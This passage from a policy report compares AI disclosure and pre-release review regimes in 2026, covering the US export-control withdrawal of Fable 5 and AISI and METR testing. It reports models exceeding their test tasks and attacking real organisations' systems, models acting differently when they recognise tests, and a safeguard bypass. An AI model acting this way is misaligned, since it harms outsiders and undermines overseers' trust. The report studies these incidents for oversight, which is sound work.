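| EU AI Act | A notice of the model; under the Code, a full model report | Yes, but the company chooses the tests | Release | The AI Office must find a breach or a serious risk |
| SB 53 | A public framework and model report; confidential risk summaries and incident reports | Only what the company's framework promises | Release | The attorney general must prove a violation |
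| RAISE Act | Much the same, plus corporate details | Much the same | Release | The state must prove a violation |
| Illinois law | Much the same | An annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Release | The state must prove a violation |
| China's filing rules | A security assessment with test results | Yes, with fixed pass marks | No public launch | The company must show that it meets the standard |

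By these settings, the European system is notification followed by something close to registration. The American state laws are weaker forms of registration, because the company decides much of what a complete file contains. Under all four Western laws, a developer that reports a dangerous capability can normally still release the model until an authority intervenes. The state laws give authorities little basis to intervene unless the developer has broken a rule.

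### Limits of compliance records

A count of violations under SB 53 could mislead because each company writes many of its own rules. Suppose one developer promises to test for twelve dangers and publishes results for eleven, while another promises to test "where appropriate" and publishes a single paragraph. The first has broken the law and the second may not have, even though the first disclosed far more. OpenAI exposed itself to the Midas complaint by promising specific tiers, so lawyers for OpenAI and its competitors may conclude that vaguer promises are safer.

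It is also hard to tell how much of the information was published because of the law. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page for California's reporting portal, says that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Comparing states will not settle the question, because the same few companies operate throughout the country and will have followed California's rules for a year before those of New York and Illinois begin. Comparing what each developer published before 2026 with what it has published since would be better, but models and their risks changed greatly over the same period.

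Some of the most valuable effects would not appear in the filings. A developer might run an extra test or postpone a release because it did not want to publish a bad result. Another might avoid a test for the same reason, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. Both could then file complete, punctual reports with nothing alarming in them. Someone other than the developer would have to test the models to tell the two cases apart.

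## United States review of AI models before release in 2026

No American law requires developers to get federal approval before releasing an AI model. In June 2026, however, federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third, and neither company gave the public access until officials agreed.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not offer it to the public. Under a scheme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), selected organisations used the model to find flaws in important software before attackers could. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the company then extended access to about 150 more organisations. SecurityBrief US reports that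 Anthropic was also discussing the model's use in attack and defence with federal officials. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows:

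1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
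4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

In the third step, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, which may be long before the public does. Journalists often describe this step wrongly. For example, O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government can vet a model for up to 30 days before its public release. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which finishes training on 1 March and starts selling access on 1 June, lets trusted partners in on 1 April. The government's access then runs from 2 March at the earliest until 1 April, not from 2 May to 1 June as O'Brien's description implies.

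The earlier window lets officials see the model before anyone else outside the company and leaves more time to repair systems the model could be used to attack. However, the developer may still be building the safeguards for the public version, so officials could finish their review without testing them. A developer could also offer only a week, since thirty days is the maximum.

The order adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. On paper, this was voluntary notification, with the valuable addition that officials could test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's file. By default, the model would be released, and the order does not specify what officials should do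 if a test alarms them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model could go through the review without anyone checking whether it helps with biological weapons.

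### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, when agencies had barely begun to design the review. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering requests that look dangerous.

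At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no details of the security concern.

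The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The danger depends on what people could already do without Fable. When Anthropic gave the same material to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the exploit reproduced the demonstration. Amazon's researchers had therefore found a gap in the safeguards, but apparently not one that gave users a new ability. Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that the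 capabilities in the Amazon report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for withdrawing the model because of the old safeguards looks weak.

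According to Fortune (2026), a Commerce Department letter on 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for limited use but mentioned no change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 users regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". An order the president had signed four weeks earlier stated that it did not authorise any such approval requirement.

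Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to major new models together with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. This would close the gap left by the order's 30-day window. The company offered staff and computing power for the tests, and proposed that the industry score each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find out about it. Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first point, but in June officials and developers had no agreed way to judge this.

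### OpenAI's restricted preview

The government acted earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

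OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. The first would be notification and the second approval, though the same companies would get access either way.

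OpenAI had already tested the model on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its internal policy. OpenAI had also used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, methods of defeating safeguards across many kinds of request.

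CAISI then ran more tests, and company staff met officials. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released it two days later.

### What the reviews found and changed

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Three days after release to partners | Before release |
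| How | Export controls | Export controls | A request |
| Access during the review | None | None, then a small group from 26 June | About 20 companies |
| Published finding | A narrow way round the safeguards | None | None from the government's tests |
| Published change to the model or safeguards | A stricter classifier | None | None attributed to the review |
| Outcome | Public access from 1 July | Access for selected organisations | Public release on 9 July |

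No government review in these cases publicly exposed a dangerous capability that the developer had missed. Anthropic itself discovered what Mythos could do. Amazon found the gap in Fable's safeguards, although Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped examine them before the launch. OpenAI published the main cyber results for GPT-5.6 before CAISI had finished testing. CAISI may have found more, and officials would have good reason not to disclose a flaw that someone could still exploit. The reviews may therefore have been more useful than they appear, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

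The effect on the companies' behaviour is easier to see. Carpenter and Ezell argued that approval works largely through what companies do in advance to satisfy the regulator. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before launching, two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its models. Fear of the same treatment cannot be the whole explanation, because on 5 June, a week before the export controls, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would take part in the voluntary scheme.

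The delays were short by the standards of chemical regulation. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview, and the controls on Fable lasted 18 days. Delays of that length are roughly 3–6% of the life of a model that stays in use for 10 to 15 months. Withdrawing Fable was probably more disruptive than one would expect from these figures, because businesses had already started to rely on it and got a few hours' notice at most.

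### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the framework as a set of tests of hacking ability. A White House official would not immediately explain what the tests measured or how the government would report the results. The White House briefed AI companies at a meeting the next day.

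The White House did not publish the text of its framework for testing AI models. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details were confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that they still were in September. By 13 October, the public still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether companies could share models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

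A developer in Europe or California can look up how much computing power brings a model under the law. In the federal scheme, only people with access to the classified benchmarks know the threshold, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. There are sound reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a company that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and some questions might reveal weaknesses in government systems. But Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the benchmarks classified and still publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Officials could also disclose how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, and how a company can contest it without revealing the questions.

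Even a well-run review of this kind would have come too late for the incidents disclosed that summer. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The order's review begins at most 30 days before a developer shares a model with partners, so it does not cover what the model does inside the company before then.

### Whether this amounted to licensing

Some observers had expected the voluntary scheme to become compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls predicting, when Trump signed the order, that it would in practice establish pre-approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, takes the same view. It argues that several steps, none of which created a licensing regime alone, together gave the president control over the standards for new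 models, who gets them early, and when the public can use them. By mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described a general shift of power from the companies to the government.

The Center for American Progress slightly overstates the legal conflict when it calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. The clause provides only that the order itself authorises no licensing, and the Commerce Department relied on separate national security powers. In practice the distinction gave developers little protection, because a company could decline the voluntary review but now knew that officials had another way to take its model off the market.

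By the definitions this report uses for other systems, the default had changed. Fable stayed offline until officials were satisfied, and OpenAI waited for clearance though the law did not require it to. The burden of proof had also moved. Anthropic says the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass when it acted, and the company then had to persuade officials that the model was safe enough to return.

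The center worries mainly about abuse. Its hypothetical examples are the government secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or delaying a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had tried to designate a "supply chain risk", so outsiders had reason to question its motives. OpenAI had no comparable dispute and still faced restrictions, although by request rather than by order as with Anthropic. This suggests that hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the restrictions.

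The Cato Institute objects that the government gave no public reasons and offered no route of appeal, so Anthropic had to negotiate in private. It also infers that companies refusing the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Fable does not fit that inference well, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch. The case suggests that taking part did not protect a company either.

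Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the bureau's inconsistency in stopping Fable while allowing companies to sell advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

The government has said little in its own defence. A Commerce Department spokesman told reporters that it had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Sacks's remark implies a better argument, that officials could hardly ignore a company that called its own product a serious danger. When they heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards, they did not know how much danger this added, and a hosted model can be switched back on. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This argument supports a pause of a few days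 better than one of 18 days, since Anthropic could quickly compare Fable with other models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cooperated but raised objections. OpenAI said government control over access should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others, but it accepted the preview as the surest path to a wide release. Anthropic said that if officials recalled every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress and Cato also want Congress to write the rules, and several current bills would write some form of review into law.

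### Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the request was meant to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

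Limiting access before release makes some sense if a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, since each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model or its findings could leak. But it also weakens the search for dangers. Testers choose different methods and miss different things, so a second team is most useful before release, while the developer can still act on its findings. If the American review used up the available time, the British one would have to happen after release or not at all.

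The administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither the request nor its withdrawal seems to have come with a published rule, so another change could be just as sudden.

### The September accord and its deadlines

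On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", to have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and to set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei, standing with him, said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

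Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety and told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A White House task force, the SI Force, now oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

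CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it may be less independent than before. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes how officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's judgement matters more in an informal system than it would under a statute, because there are no published criteria for checking its work. If political staff can influence its conclusions, its clearances and restrictions become less convincing evidence of whether a model is safe.

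On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord has no penalties for missing any of these deadlines.

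The outside auditors will start about a year before Illinois makes annual audits compulsory. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and four weeks is very little time to choose one for work that few firms have ever done. The auditors will mainly assess whether a company's controls work, so they may never run the long cyber tests that would reveal an unknown capability. If they did find one, they would report it to a committee of the company's directors, who could postpone a release but would not have to.

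## What tests can find before a model is released

Whatever the September accord's auditors end up checking, other groups already test models for dangerous capabilities and published several results in 2026. Most of these concern hacking, probably because testers can easily see whether a model got into a system. Much less is public about biological weapons, so lessons from hacking tests may not apply to them.

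### Two simulated networks

Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and has models attack them without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

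Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a hacking ability it had discovered itself, so AISI's result mainly supported that decision rather than causing it. The restriction also limited who could prepare for such models. Axios reported that at one point the NSA and CAISI had access but CISA, which protects civilian federal networks, did not.

The Last Ones contains a route that AISI planted for the attacker to find. Its hardest network so far has none, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, so a model has to discover its own way in. AISI tried three OpenAI models on it. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

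| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest single run took the five hours in the headline. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared this with the five months AISI took to build the network, which doesn't measure how long human attackers would need. No figure for that seems to have been published.

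AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, which may be more than a customer could get from them. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than this test required.

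AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on the 17th. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI's results support that rating. OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky requests and vetted customers who wanted broader access. But it had given GPT-6 Astra the same rating in September, so it had probably planned most of these measures before AISI started testing. If the test had found something unexpected, OpenAI would have had only four days to change the model.

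### How effort changes the result

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and testers usually limit how many it can use to keep tests affordable. AISI and Irregular, a private evaluator, raised this limit in tests described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

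AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings. A tester who doubled the limit to 4 million would measure about 10% and could easily conclude that the model was not very dangerous.

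The extra computing was cheap. Attempts with the 50-million limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, although a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. The pattern may not hold outside hacking. AISI mentions results from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which suggest that extra computing does not help in the same way on some software engineering tasks.

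Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder, so how well it could have done is unknown. Time limits can also hide what a model is able to do. GPT-6 Astra's median time on the harder network was 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures.

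What a test finds also depends on the number of attempts. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, a tester who tried once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and a tester who tried three times would have had a 34% chance of seeing only failures. Even ten failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would produce them about 5% of the time, and an attacker who fails can usually try again.

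The tester's software also affects the score. AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it during a long attempt. It could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from such software and how much from the models. A low score is therefore almost impossible to interpret unless it is reported with the token limit, the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts. AISI notes that some organisations now report their limits, but many still don't do so consistently.

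### Tests that models outgrow

A test that the best models pass every time cannot show which of them is more dangerous. Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. AISI also has its own set of short exercises, the longest of which is rated at 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all the longest ones, so AISI was left very unsure how much harder a task the models could manage.

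AISI expected its hardest network to challenge models for some time, but models beat it the first time AISI used it. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months of expert work. The main constraint is therefore the supply of people who can design good tests, and they have to start long before a developer submits a model. An authority that began designing a test when it received a notice would probably not finish within 90 days.

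Comparing models with people is also getting harder. METR and the research group Epoch AI ask models to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that current models can complete tasks that would take people weeks. Few testers can afford weeks of expert work for each human baseline, so they may have to rely on estimates.

Test designers' difficulty ratings can also mislead. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39% of the "hard" challenges but 30% of the "medium" ones. If a law required the hard tests only for models that did well on the medium ones, GPT-6 Astra might never have taken the hard tests.

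### What outside testers found

In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suspected there was more. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, METR thought Anthropic's results might be weaker evidence than they seemed.

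METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An authority that had to decide before release would not have had that evidence.

AISI found a more serious problem in Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of missing this behaviour.

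Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both traits in earlier system cards, but AISI's test showed what they could lead a model to do when it had a real internet connection.

The test also harmed outsiders, which complicates the case for more testing. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. For GPT-6 Astra, it used other AI models to simulate the whole scenario, so the model's actions had no real-world effects. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted attacks outside its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

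AISI did this work before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, so going ahead with the release was not necessarily reckless. To judge the release, officials would also have needed to test the model with its classifiers on.

### Anthropic's risk report and the evidence behind it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The topics in the August 2026 edition include misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent hacking incidents.

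Three METR researchers checked that part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to expect a low risk as models become more capable.

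The researchers had read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, so the public at least learned that the withheld examples had affected the researchers' conclusion.

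Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from the report. METR had much deeper access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work on one question at one company, whereas the first German audit of chemical dossiers took less than half a working day per file.

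A developer whose models speed up its research may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone expects. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In its public report, it put the acceleration below that threshold. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was just under two times, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

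METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's main measurement, made on a later set of models, was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After eleven weeks inside the company, METR still could not determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

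Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is sensible, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. An authority with a duty of confidentiality could examine such evidence without publishing it, as the EPA does with trade secrets in chemical notices.

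Some people doubt that METR deserves that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that they have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. It took no payment for the acceleration study, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. More staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would answer part of the criticism, but Anthropic could still withdraw access unless a law gave evaluators a right to it.

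### Three teams and one blind spot

One response to unreliable tests is to have several teams test the same model. Suppose three teams each have a 60% chance of detecting a danger. If their results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, compared with 40% for one team.

The benefit is much smaller if the teams miss many of the same dangers. Suppose the methods they share cannot reveal 30% of dangers, perhaps because every team uses the same low token limit. Each team must then catch about 86% of the remaining dangers to find 60% overall. Together the three teams miss 30.2%, compared with 40% for one team alone, an improvement of only about ten percentage points. If all three miss exactly the same dangers, the second and third teams find nothing new.

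Testing teams are more likely to miss the same problems if they use the same public benchmarks, receive the same unfinished version of a model or work from the same official list of dangers. Once one team has tested a model, an authority would probably learn more by adding one team with a different method than by adding two that repeat the first team's work.

### What emerged after release

About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, part of the improvement could be luck. But the new version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as an attack on an industrial control system that no model,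 including the earlier Mythos, had completed before.

An official who cleared the first version based on that test would have been wrong about its successor within weeks, even though the product had the same name. This resembles the electricity grid example, except that here the model changed after the test.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though it still considered the risk low. Testing the model's abilities before release would not have revealed this fault, because finding it required testing the safeguards while they were running.

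Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, after two governments' testers and several private ones had examined them. Even careful testers can miss a rare weakness. If one shows up in one conversation in 100,000, a team that holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases in that time. Whether anybody recognises those cases depends on how well the developer monitors use, and METR found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

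### Incidents inside laboratories

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during tests of models' hacking skills and did not involve a public release. AISI cites such cases involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR, and then found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

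By then the public had been using the finished model for months. METR had also published its review in March, after the incident but before Anthropic identified it. The prospect of an outside review seems to have helped expose the incident, even though METR did not find it. Hewlett-Packard's audit had a somewhat similar effect under TSCA, when the company went through its records and reported previously unreported risks.

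Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outside team could not have learned this from a few dozen runs, so officials who want to know about rare behaviour need access to the developer's records as well as the model.

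All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Running more models through the same tests repeated the mistake and did not reveal it.

Using a model for ordinary work inside a laboratory also carries risks. In August Anthropic revealed that it had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE reports that staff used it heavily, including to write software and generate training data. A model used this way can affect a company's systems, and even the training of its successor, before any check at release. In the earlier example, the company's staff could use the model from 1 March, three months before it went on sale.

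Outsiders can examine this stage if companies agree. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least one developer also runs its own check before internal deployment, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models at that point. Even a review before internal deployment may be too late for some dangers, because the January incident involved an early version of a model and happened during a test.

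### Access and timing under each design

The evidence suggests the following minimum for each design to have a good chance of finding a dangerous capability:

| Design | What officials need access to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The model without its safeguards, and a log of every relevant test the developer has run | Notice before internal use, and official tests before release |
| Registration | Results from prescribed tests, including the limits on tokens, time and attempts, with a right to repeat some of them | A first file before internal use, and new results before release and after major changes |
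| Pre-approval | The model with and without its safeguards, internal records, and staff | Work starting during training, and decisions before internal use and before release |

Under notification, the right to test matters most. Without it, officials see only the results the company chose to produce, such as the one poor score in the electricity grid example. The review can be short if the tests are ready, since AISI ran a dozen attacks on its hardest network in four days. But officials need access well before the review period ends, so that they have time to act on what they find before the model goes on sale.

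A registration rule has to specify how much effort goes into a test as well as what it measures. "A test of hacking ability" could mean one attempt with 2 million tokens or twelve attempts lasting several days, and the two could give opposite results. The authority would also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models, and change some of the questions without warning so that developers cannot prepare for them. It could keep the unredacted file confidential while publishing enough for outsiders to check that each required result exists.

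Pre-approval requires the deepest access, because officials have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. They need to measure the model's abilities without safeguards and then test the safeguards on the version the developer plans to sell. If one question about one company took METR eleven weeks, an authority that started only after training ended would have to delay the release or decide without understanding much of the evidence. A team working inside the company during training could avoid some of that delay.

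A decision made even earlier, before training, would have to rely on forecasts, and recent forecasts have been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. It later roughly halved that doubling time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded even the faster trend. An authority could still use a checkpoint before training to inspect security and agree on a testing plan, but it would need to test early versions of the model during training to check the forecast.

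## How current bills and proposals differ

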